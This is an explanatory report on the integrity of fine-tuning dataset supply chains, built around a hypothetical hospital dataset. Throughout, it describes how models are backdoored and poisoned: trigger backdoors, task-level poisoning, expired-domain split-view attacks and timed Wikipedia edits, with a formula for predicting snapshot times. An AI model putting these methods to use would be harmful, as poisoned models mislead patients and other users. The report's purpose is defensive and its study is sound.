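# Supply chain integrity of datasets used to fine-tune sector-specific models

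## What is a fine-tuning dataset's supply chain, and what does integrity mean for it?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task or field. Hospitals, banks, law firms and software companies use it to make a general language model sector-specific, often with examples that come from somebody else. The supply chain of a fine-tuning dataset is the series of people, organisations and programs that create, alter, store and pass on those examples before training starts. Anyone in the chain who can change the examples can, to some degree, change the model. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *PoisonForge*, a benchmark of how models respond to tampered training data, that developers often take these datasets from public repositories or outside vendors, and that nobody verifies the chain behind them.

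### How a general model becomes a specialist

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast collection of general text. The result is a base model that others can build on. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. Olmo 3 7B, a much smaller open model, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

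In continued pretraining, a model is trained further on raw text from a single field. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), a study of Italian medical models, assembled about 126 million words from 1,972,254 anonymised health records. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes EHR-R1, a model whose developers used 3.5 million patient records. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that, after later fine-tuning, medical models retained up to 87% of the content they had memorised during continued pretraining.

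Fine-tuning most often uses instruction–response pairs, each made up of a request and a good answer to it. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the answer becomes more probable after the request. General-purpose assistants need a lot of these pairs. The Olmo 3 recipe, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces it, has 2.1 million examples, followed by 150,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Specialist sets are far smaller. Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven hospitals, and *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (2026) has 1,077 expert-checked medical questions, 861 of them for training. A typical training set in *PoisonForge* has about 1,000 examples and 171,000 tokens. Olmo 3 7B's pretraining text is roughly 35 million times larger.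 One person could read a set as small as the *PoisonForge* one in a few days, and could also write a noticeable share of it.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the base model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the developer trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the width of the thin matrices) is 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, observe that such methods have made fine-tuning practical for individual developers, and that people now commonly share their adapters openly. A hospital that downloads an adapter takes on the effects of someone else's dataset without seeing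 the data.

### One clinical dataset, from ward to training run

A hypothetical hospital group wants a model to answer patients' questions about their own hospital stay, and will train it on 1,000 question-and-answer records. The details of this example come from real datasets. Several are test sets and some are too small to train on, but their makers follow much the same steps as makers of fine-tuning datasets.

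For a clinical dataset, the chain starts on a ward, where doctors and nurses write notes for their colleagues. Researchers then collect the notes, remove names, choose excerpts and find questions to go with them. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025) matches notes from one medical institution with posts from one public health forum. Each record therefore combines text from a closed hospital system with text from a site where members of the public write what they like.

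The next stage is labelling. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes the ArchEHR-QA 2026 dataset, in which each case holds the patient's question, a clinician's shorter rewording of it, a note excerpt in numbered sentences, a clinician's answer, and links from the answer to the sentences that support it. Such labelling takes skilled labour. For *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), 11 physicians and a nurse spent three weeks reviewing and revising the data. Other teams use language models to write the questions and answers. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) lists one such dataset, EHR-DS-QA, which was written by two models. The developers of those models become part of the dataset's supply chain, probably without knowing it.

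The next step is cleaning the data. For *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), clinicians checked machine-generated entries against patients' charts. The researchers dropped 75 of 750 entries because the annotations were incomplete, and kept 508 of the remaining 675. A third clinician settled disagreements about relevance and phrasing. The standard was lower for answers, which could stay if at least one annotator found nothing false, missing or irrelevant in them.

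The research group publishes the file on a dataset hub, a public site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, and an engineer at the hospital group downloads it. The engineer mixes it with other sets, perhaps general conversation to keep the model fluent, and starts the training run. A mix can include many sources of very different sizes. In the Olmo 3 recipe, 302,406 examples come from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, 7,132 from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, and 69 from a set of fixed answers. Unless somebody labels each row, the merged file no longer shows where any row came from. Fine-tuning data can also be reused in earlier stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 1.1 billion tokens from an older fine-tuning set in the mix for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

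### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and correctness

Integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authorisation since a stated point. The choice of point matters because a file can be intact since publication and still contain an answer that someone altered a month before that. Authenticity means that the data comes from the person or organisation named as its source. Provenance is the record of where the data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Correctness means that the content is true and suits the buyer's intended use.

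Official texts tend to combine these meanings of integrity. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, adopts a definition that covers provenance, lineage and, for data in transit, whether it "has verifiably not been changed unexpectedly". *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), guidance from the software-security non-profit OWASP, classes tampering with training data as an integrity attack because it makes a model's predictions less accurate. A buyer who hears that a dataset "has integrity" could take that as an assurance of anything from an intact file transfer to correct medical content.

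The clinical dataset could have one of these properties and lack all the others. Suppose a stranger invents 1,000 records, with several dangerous doses among the answers, and uploads them to a hub under a well-known hospital's name with no account of their origin. If every download matches the upload bit for bit, the dataset still has integrity since upload.

Suppose instead that the hospital's own researchers publish the file, so it is authentic, but someone with access to their shared drive had altered forty answers after the clinicians approved them. The altered answers are wrong, and nobody kept a log. If the researchers signed the file on the day of publication, their digital signature (a cryptographic proof that a key-holder vouched for a file) would still verify.

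A dataset can also have provenance without being intact, authentic or correct, though this case is more unusual. For example, a complete log might trace each record from ward to hub, including an unauthorised edit that put a wrong dose into an answer. The edit leaves the data neither intact nor correct, and if a reseller then puts another hospital's name on the file, the data is no longer authentic either. The buyer would still have an accurate history of it.

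Finally, an anonymous user might copy an outdated hospital dataset, update the doses to match current guidance without asking anyone, and upload the result under the hospital's name with no note of the changes. A careful buyer would still have good reason to refuse the dataset, even though every answer in it is now correct.

Correctness matters most to the patient and is the hardest of the four to certify by technical means. The NSA guidance recommends content credentials, which are cryptographically protected records of a file's origin and edits, but notes that this information alone cannot establish whether the content is "true". Suitability adds another difficulty, because answers that reflect one hospital's practice may be accurate there but misleading in a hospital with different protocols.

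### Poisoning, backdoors and honest mistakes

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training examples to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data.

One common aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. Li, Liu and colleagues list triggers subtler than a code word, such as long text templates, themes and cues that cross from one language to another.

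Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of targeted test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. If a tester adds the trigger to 200 prompts and the model answers 180 of them in German, the rate is 90%. Souly and colleagues also measured how well the backdoor stayed hidden by counting how often the model kept to its normal language when the prompt had no trigger or only a lookalike. Papers define success differently, so their rates may not be directly comparable. *PoisonForge* counts a response as a success if the attacker's chosen word appears anywhere in it, so a passing mention in a long story scores the same as a story built around the word. An 80% rate by that measure describes a very different amount of harm from an 80% rate for a model that obeys dangerous requests.

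Poisoning can also work without a special trigger. In the *PoisonForge* experiments, the attacker adds a few examples of one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and each response mentions a chosen place, name, animal or year. After training, the task itself leads the model to mention the chosen content. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), which presents a method for auditing such models, points out that an auditor may know neither which task the attacker chose nor what content to look for.

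A backdoor in the clinical model might suppress advice about follow-up appointments whenever a question contains an odd phrase. Ordinary testing would miss it because no tester would think to type the phrase. Task-level poisoning might make the model name one company's product in every answer about discharge medication. Any patient or tester who asked about discharge medication could see the product name, but the tester would have to find it suspicious to detect the attack. The distinction is less clear when an attacker picks a topic, because Li, Liu and colleagues would count the topic as a trigger. A workable way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people who don't know about the attack will set it off in everyday use.

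Accidental errors are common and can do the same damage as an attack. In the *Living Benchmark* project, clinicians reviewed 675 fully annotated entries and removed 167, about a quarter, for ordinary faults. The standard dose in *PoisonForge* is ten poisoned examples for every 1,000 clean ones. If an attacker added that dose to data as faulty as the *Living Benchmark* entries were before review, the poisoned examples would be a small fraction of the bad rows.

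Consistency usually distinguishes poisoned examples, which all pull the model in the same direction, from random mistakes, which pull it in different ones. But a faulty cleaning script that turns micrograms into milligrams also produces consistent errors. Bad behaviour after fine-tuning does not prove tampering either, since Li, Liu and colleagues found in their own tests that entirely benign examples can weaken a model's safety training. The file does not show whether an error was deliberate, but intent still matters when choosing a defence because an attacker, unlike a broken script, can adapt to a new check.

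### Who might tamper, and what they can reach

Experimenters usually assume an attacker with modest powers. In *PoisonForge*, the attacker can insert examples but cannot change the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. Several kinds of people in the clinical supply chain have at least that much power.

Outsiders have no access to anyone's internal systems, so they target data the chain takes in from the public. They can post on the health forum or upload a lookalike dataset to the hub. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, they can buy an expired domain on the list and change what later downloaders receive, as the NSA guidance warns. They can't reach the hospital notes unless they break in.

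A supplier, such as a data vendor or labelling contractor, controls the whole file and usually its paperwork. Even an honest supplier may have an attacker on its staff. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom adversaries could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this kind of attack less than that of poisoning the public web.

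Annotators can alter only the records assigned to them, but in a small dataset that is a large share. If twelve clinicians split 1,000 records evenly, each handles about 83, eight times the number of poisoned examples in the standard *PoisonForge* set. An annotator can also easily pass off a deliberately wrong answer as a mistake.

Employees of the publisher or the hospital group can have wider access, including to the storage drive, the cleaning script and the list of datasets in the mix. They can make changes after the clinicians have finished checking. For this reason, the NSA guidance is that organisations should protect data against insiders from the moment they take it in.

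Activists differ from other attackers in motive more than in access. Someone who opposes a vaccine or a drug could post on the forum like any outsider, or take work as an annotator. They don't need the attack to make money, so an estimate of what a fraudster could earn from the clinical model is little help in predicting whether an activist would attempt one.

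## Where does sector-specific fine-tuning data come from?

An organisation that wants to fine-tune a model can download a dataset, scrape one from the web, buy one, pay experts to write one, use its own records, or have another model generate the examples. The route determines who handles the data and how much the organisation can find out about those handlers. Many datasets have come by more than one route.

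### Downloads from dataset hubs

The Financial PhraseBank is a much-reused public finance dataset that Malo, Sinha and colleagues published with *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (2014). It has about 4,840 sentences from English-language news about companies on the Helsinki stock exchange. Sixteen people with a background in finance labelled the sentences positive, negative or neutral, with at least five labelling each one.

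In *PIXIU* (2023), Xie, Han and colleagues used the PhraseBank to help train FinMA, a family of financial language models. They combined each sentence with ten differently worded instructions, which produced 48,450 examples, more than a third of the roughly 136,600 in their collection. If somebody had changed one label in their copy of the PhraseBank, the wrong answer could have appeared ten times in the new dataset.

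A dataset may pass through journalists, annotators and two research teams before it reaches a hub, and the account that uploads it may belong to none of them. A downloader sees the account's name, the uploader's description, and a history of changes since the upload. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that compares fine-tuning datasets, notes that information about origins is typically scattered across papers, hub pages and blogs, and rarely follows a standard format.

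Anyone who downloads the data can at least read every row. PhraseBank users can also see how strongly the annotators agreed, because the dataset has separate files for different levels of agreement, but they can't see which annotator chose which label.

### Web scraping

*ChatDoctor* (Yunxiang Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a medical model on about 100,000 patient-doctor conversations from HealthCareMagic, an online consultation site. The researchers filtered the conversations, removed identifying details and corrected the grammar. The people who handled this data therefore include the thousands of strangers who wrote it, the site's staff, and the researchers who cleaned it.

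A team that scrapes its own data can log each page's address and the time it was scraped, then check the data against the page later. People who download the finished ChatDoctor file get questions and answers without page addresses. Even if they find an original conversation, its wording may differ from the file's because the grammar was corrected, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. They also have to trust that HealthCareMagic checked its doctors' credentials.

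### Purchases and licences

Data vendors sell or license ready-made datasets, sometimes at high prices. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives asking prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a start-to-finish record of a complex piece of work.

Some vendors use emails, chats and business records from bankrupt companies to build simulated workplaces for training models. One of them, Humanlaya, looks for companies that had about 100 employees at their peak. An AI developer that buys such a simulation may struggle to find anyone from the defunct company who can confirm that an email is genuine.

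The buyer usually receives the files, a contract and the vendor's account of how it made the data. That account can be unreliable. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) cites Jinyan Su, who researches post-training (the stages of training that follow pretraining). According to Su, many small start-ups sell almost nothing but model-generated data that a person has checked only briefly, if at all.

The article also describes vendors that use large numbers of accounts to collect worked solutions from leading models, then resell them as premium reasoning data. The developers of those models are trying to stop this, so the vendors have good reason not to document the source. Some buyers may prefer not to ask where the data came from. A purchasing manager said that outside vendors act as a buffer between AI developers and work that is legally questionable because of copyright or privacy.

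Some Chinese developers now test the data they buy from each vendor by training a model with and without it, and they blacklist vendors whose data doesn't help. Although this is a good test of usefulness, it is a poor check on integrity, because a dataset that improves a model's legal reasoning could also contain a backdoor. A bad dataset can also affect more than one customer. A vice-president of the US supplier Mercor told 虎嗅网 that vendors deliver some datasets to a single laboratory but may deliver others to several.

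### Commissioned expert work

*CUAD* (2021), a dataset of commercial contracts, is one of the better-documented commissioned datasets. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built it with the Atticus Project, a legal non-profit. Trained law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, labelled 41 types of clause in 510 contracts, producing more than 13,000 labels. The team estimated that the work would have cost over $2 million at $500 an hour.

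The contracts come from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public database of company filings. A buyer can therefore compare the text of a contract with the official copy, which is better evidence of origin than is available for most fine-tuning data. The labels have no official copy, so checking them means paying another lawyer to read the clause.

Paying to have a dataset relabelled can be worthwhile. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile of one of the largest suppliers, reports that Surge relabelled a Google dataset of Reddit posts sorted by emotion and judged 30% of the original labels to be severely wrong. Surge sells labelling, so it had an interest in finding mistakes, but some of its examples are hard to dispute, such as a sarcastic remark about cold McDonald's that an annotator had labelled as love.

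### The market for expert-written data

A few companies dominate this market, at least in the United States. Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, against $870 million for Scale AI, according to Contrary Research. Handshake, which started as a recruitment site for students, reached annualised revenue of $1 billion from AI training in 2026. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. Its network includes more than five million experts, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive (Foody, 2026).

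Companies that build general models provided about 91% of Mercor's $614 million in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). That mix may be changing, as Mercor's fundraising material lists Citi among its customers, and Foody now pitches the same experts and methods to ordinary companies that want to train an open model on their own kind of work. A bank that accepts the offer will share a supplier, and possibly individual annotators, with the largest AI developers.

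Published pay rates vary widely by profession. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) cites a Mercor listing that offered financial advisers $90 to $150. Surge's recruitment arm advertises $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance.

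Mercor passes on about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a client would pay roughly $225 an hour for an adviser who earns $150. Advertised rates may be a poor guide to typical earnings. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day in total. That averages about $133 a day each.

Subcontracting makes it hard for a buyer to learn who did the work. Surge recruits through a subsidiary called Data Annotation, whose website doesn't mention Surge. In a study for the Dutch research group SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva identified at least 30 intermediaries that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Silva worked from public sources and expects the list to be incomplete. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose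 which annotation services they had used for their models.

The workers may know just as little about the buyer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She answered an advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles, which sent her to Mercor. Mercor required a background check and monitoring software on her computer, then put her on a project where several hundred people were writing questions, ideal answers and marking criteria. Other workers then reviewed the results. Managers called the buyer only "the client".

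This secrecy might protect the buyer a little, because an annotator who wants to sabotage one particular bank's model can't easily tell which project to join. It doesn't protect against an annotator willing to damage any financial model.

虎嗅网 describes a Chinese order that was subcontracted several times. A Beijing developer wanted 100,000 question-and-answer items in law, medicine and programming, and budgeted 50 yuan (about $7) for each. The main contractor kept nearly 40% and passed the work to regional firms at 30 yuan an item. Those firms passed it to campus agents and organisers of part-time workers at 12 to 15 yuan. The students who wrote the answers got 1.5 to 3 yuan an item, at most 6% of the developer's budget.

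Buyers could typically check only 3% to 5% of items, so contractors prepared the first 5% carefully and filled in the rest with scripts. This works only if the buyer checks the first items instead of sampling the whole delivery at random. In a random sample of 3,000 items, about 2,850 would have been filler. The article relays another outlet's reporting on a single order, so it is evidence that this can happen but doesn't establish how often.

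### An organisation's own records, and records from partners

An organisation knows most about its fine-tuning data when the data comes from its own records. A hospital can compare a training example with the live patient record, look up who edited the note and ask the doctor who wrote it. The people with access are mostly its own staff and software suppliers. MoFo, a law firm that advises companies on fine-tuning, recommends encrypting the training data, keeping it apart from other data and restricting access to it.

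Internal archives can still contain a lot of outside text. Bloomberg pretrained, rather than fine-tuned, *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) on 363 billion tokens of financial documents from its archives. About 298 billion of those tokens came from web pages Bloomberg had gathered, and about 5 billion came from its own news and analysis. Hospital records also include letters from other clinics and messages from patients.

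Institutions also share records with one another. MIMIC-IV-Note contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers get the notes from PhysioNet, a controlled repository, after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement. They know which hospital the notes came from and can read all of them, but they have no access to the hospital's own systems.

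Federated learning avoids moving the records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes in the weights to a coordinator, which combines them. This improves privacy, but the coordinator can't inspect the training examples and has to trust each hospital's data handling.

### Generation by another model

Developers often use model-generated data to avoid privacy restrictions and the cost of experts. In *Publicly Shareable Clinical Large Language Model Built on Synthetic Clinical Notes*, Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to turn published case reports into about 158,000 artificial clinical notes with matching questions and answers, then trained a model called Asclepius on them. Each note keeps the identifier of its case report, so a buyer can compare it with the original.

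The buyer can't inspect how the model that wrote the notes was trained, and a generated dataset may carry traits of that model that nobody can see by reading the examples. A careful record of how the data was generated would include the exact model version and the instructions it received, because a commercial model can change or disappear, after which nobody may be able to repeat the process.

### How one coding dataset spread

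Code Alpaca shows how quickly a single generated dataset can spread. Developer Sahil Chaudhary published it in 2023 with about 20,000 programming tasks and answers, all written by an OpenAI model.

Luo, Xu and colleagues used Code Alpaca as the starting point for *WizardCoder* (2023). They had a model rewrite the tasks into harder ones and answer those, which brought the total to about 78,000 examples, and then trained the open coding model StarCoder on both the original and new examples. In the same year, Ivison, Wang and colleagues included Code Alpaca in the training mix for Tülu 2, a set of general assistants in three sizes.

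Another developer then published evol-codealpaca-v1, an open dataset of about 110,000 examples that imitates the WizardCoder data. Wei, Wang and colleagues used it to train the stronger versions of *Magicoder* (2023). Within a year, one developer's work and one commercial model had influenced at least three model families.

A wrong answer in the original Code Alpaca file could have entered both WizardCoder and Tülu 2 unchanged. It would have been less likely to survive in the rewritten examples, because the model that wrote them produced new answers, but bias in the choice of tasks might have carried over. A company that fine-tunes a Magicoder model on its own code would have to read documentation from several unconnected teams to learn that Code Alpaca was involved.

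This sort of reuse is normal. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to read the hub pages, papers and blogs behind 83 popular datasets for general use, mathematics, code and science. Working backwards from those, the agents found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. The average code dataset drew directly on almost four others, and more of the links into code datasets came from general-purpose data (39%) than from other code datasets (33%). Someone could therefore influence coding models by altering only general-purpose data.

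Developers often don't notice what their datasets inherit from earlier ones. Li, Shang and colleagues found that 46% of the open-instruct-v1 collection was redundant because it had taken in the same material by more than one path. Another dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the questions from a mathematics test called Omni-Math. Its makers had inherited the questions from upstream data rather than adding them directly. Poisoned examples could enter a dataset the same way.

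The true number of links is probably higher, since the agents could only find documented connections. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026), which traced training data for reasoning models partly by hand, found datasets that reused material from earlier ones without explicitly crediting them.

### Why specialist fields share sources, and who can check the originals

Specialist fields depend on a few data sources partly because new ones are expensive to create. Most research groups can't spend $2 million labelling legal contracts, so they use the existing CUAD dataset. Most hospitals also can't publish their notes, so many medical researchers work with records from one hospital in Boston. Fine-tuning also needs less data than pretraining. One team told 虎嗅网 that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model quite capable in a narrow field.

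Li, Shang and colleagues found a similar shortage in science, with 44 datasets compared with 285 for general use. Only 16% of the links into science datasets came from other science datasets. They did not study medicine, law or finance separately, so it is unclear how far the pattern holds in those fields. One advantage of heavy reuse is that more people have a chance to spot a fault.

Privacy rules make faults in medical data harder to confirm. US rules allow a hospital to release records after it removes 18 kinds of identifier, or after an expert finds that the risk of identifying patients is very small. Either way, the released text differs from what the doctor wrote. The makers of MIMIC, for example, shift the dates in each patient's record. An outsider can check that a copy matches the released version, but only the hospital can compare that version with the original notes.

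The data use agreement also forbids researchers to share MIMIC notes with anyone who lacks their own approved access. A customer who wants to check a vendor's MIMIC-based questions and answers against the original notes must therefore apply to PhysioNet for access. PhysioNet has warned users against sending the notes to ordinary online chatbots, so a customer who wants an AI model to look for suspicious entries needs one that meets the agreement's terms. Outsiders may have no way to check data based on private records, such as those from Yale New Haven.

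Licences cause smaller problems. CUAD's licence lets anyone copy and share the data, including for commercial use. The PhraseBank's licence allows only non-commercial use, so a bank would need separate permission to train a product on it.

The Stack, a large public collection of source code used to train many coding models, lets programmers withdraw their work and asks users to update to the newest version after withdrawals. A company that updates may no longer have the exact files it trained on if it later needs to investigate a fault in its model.

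## Where along the chain can data be tampered with?

Tampering succeeds when an attacker changes a dataset between the writing of the original text and the start of training, and the next person in the chain accepts the altered version. For the hospital group's clinical dataset, this could happen at seven stages.

| Stage | Access the attacker needs | Assumption that fails | Check that would close the gap |
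|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | An account on the health forum, or a staff login to patient records | Honest people wrote the text, and moderators have removed anything bad | Wait for moderation before copying posts, and compare notes with the record's edit history |
| Collection | Control of a listed web page, or of the collecting program | A web address still leads to the same content | Keep a copy of the content as well as the address |
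| Labelling | Work as an annotator, or permission to edit the instructions | Annotators and their instructions are sound | Send random records to a second, independent annotator, and log changes to the instructions |
| Dataset hub | The publisher's password or access token, or a new account with a similar or abandoned name | The name on the page identifies the publisher | Get the exact account name and version from the publisher by another route |
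| Download | Permission to update the dataset | The same name always brings the same file | Request one exact version and check its hash |
| Storage | A cloud key or an employee's login | The stored file hasn't changed since download | Make the file read-only, and check its hash again before training |
| Preprocessing | Permission to edit the cleaning script or the list of datasets in the mix | The script only cleans | Have a second person review each change, and account for every row added, altered or removed |

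A doctor's honest mistake in the original note could pass all of these checks, and few organisations will run them all on every dataset. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes fully vetting public datasets and third-party models as impractical for any single organisation.

### Web pages that change after a dataset lists them

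Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could do this to a real dataset, and described two attacks that would have worked on popular datasets at the time.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that link to their contents instead of containing them. Publishers of large image collections often can't distribute the pictures themselves because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so they release web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The user may therefore get a different picture from the one the publisher saw. An attacker can arrange this by buying a domain whose registration has lapsed. The attacker then controls what every new downloader receives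 from that domain, while the captions stay the same.

The domains were cheap. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. That is roughly 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. (A table in the revised paper has somewhat lower figures, from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61%.)

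Old datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of collection, an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. Working on their own machines, they also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M, about one in 400,000, and training an image classifier on the result. The classifier gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time.

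Carlini and colleagues then looked for signs that somebody had already done this by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset came out. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none among the few thousand domains they examined in LAION-400M.

After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes of the images, so that downloaders can detect swapped ones. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Three later datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, still had no hashes, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.01% of each.

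The check can also discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. A strict check would reject the other 1.8 million, including any that a website had only resized.

Most specialist text datasets are small enough to publish as complete files, which avoids this weakness. It would return if, for example, a law firm kept a list of links to court judgments and downloaded the judgments again for each training run.

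### Edits timed just before a snapshot

The other attack, frontrunning, targets sites that an attacker can change only briefly. Carlini and colleagues studied it on Wikipedia, which supplies text for pretraining and for specialist datasets such as WikiQA, a question-answering set that had more than 30,000 downloads.

Volunteers usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would probably never reach a dataset. But dataset makers work from official snapshots, which start on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition. Each takes nearly a day to make. Several programs divide up the articles and copy them in a fixed order, at about the same speed each time.

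An attacker can therefore predict when a program will copy a given article:

copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

If a program copied an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will probably copy it five hours into the next one. An attacker makes a malicious edit shortly before that time. A volunteer may reverse the edit ten minutes later, but the snapshot permanently keeps the bad version.

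The researchers made no edits. They used the edits that did and didn't make it into a snapshot to estimate when each article had been copied. By checking their predictions against those times, they estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour on average. They also used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history to measure how quickly volunteers reverse edits, and found that around 32% of reversals took more than an hour. Allowing for edits that would come too early or too late, they concluded that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles.

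This estimate leaves out account blocks and limits on rapid editing, so an attacker is unlikely to reach it across the whole site. Those limits matter much less to someone targeting a dozen articles about one drug, who could also try each article more than once. Smaller editions can be easier targets because their snapshots are more predictable. Of 35 other languages, 22 were more vulnerable than English, and the worst reached 25.3%.

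Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues reported no change to the snapshots. A company that scrapes a forum can use the same defence by collecting only posts that are at least a few days old.

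### Collection and labelling

A dataset of conversations can include anything that users typed. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) traced a working cloud key that belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, the conversation became part of the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M, and other people made about 18 copies. This was an accident, but a deliberately misleading conversation could have spread the same way. The risk extends to data that AI agents collect as they work, because an attacker can plant content in the websites or tools they use.

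Annotators can do more damage by changing the instructions than by changing answers. Suppose someone edits the clinical project's guidelines to list an outdated dose as standard. Every annotator who follows them carefully will then approve the wrong answer, and the project's agreement scores may improve. A second annotator using the same guidelines won't catch the error. To find it, the project lead would have to compare the guidelines with an approved copy.

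Second opinions work better against a single dishonest annotator, provided the project assigns them at random. If annotators can choose their own records, one person with two accounts can supply both opinions on a record.

### Accounts and names on dataset hubs

Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million datasets, each with an address made up of the owner's name and the dataset's name. An attacker who takes over a trusted address can supply tampered data to anyone who downloads from it.

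An attacker can tamper with a dataset by stealing its publisher's credentials. Programs log in to Hugging Face with access tokens, which work like passwords, and people sometimes publish them by mistake. Ayrey searched every public dataset on the site and found 221,303 working credentials for various services. These included 237 Hugging Face tokens that could change files and 70 with administrator rights over an organisation. Ayrey's employer, Truffle Security, makes software for finding leaked credentials and so has an interest in alarming results, but it confirmed that the credentials were live.

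Hugging Face uses Truffle Security's software to scan new and changed files for leaked credentials. It emails the owner when it finds one that works, but the owner has to cancel it. Two-factor login helps against stolen passwords but not stolen tokens. Organisations need a paid plan to make two-factor login compulsory for all their members, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* page.

An attacker can also take over an account name that its owner has given up. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2025 that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then upload a model with the same name as one from the deleted account, and any program that requested the original by name would receive the replacement.

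Moving a model to a new account carries a similar risk. Hugging Face normally redirects requests from the old address to the new one. As SC Media explains, the redirect stops if someone else registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same title. Users might not notice, because the old address still works.

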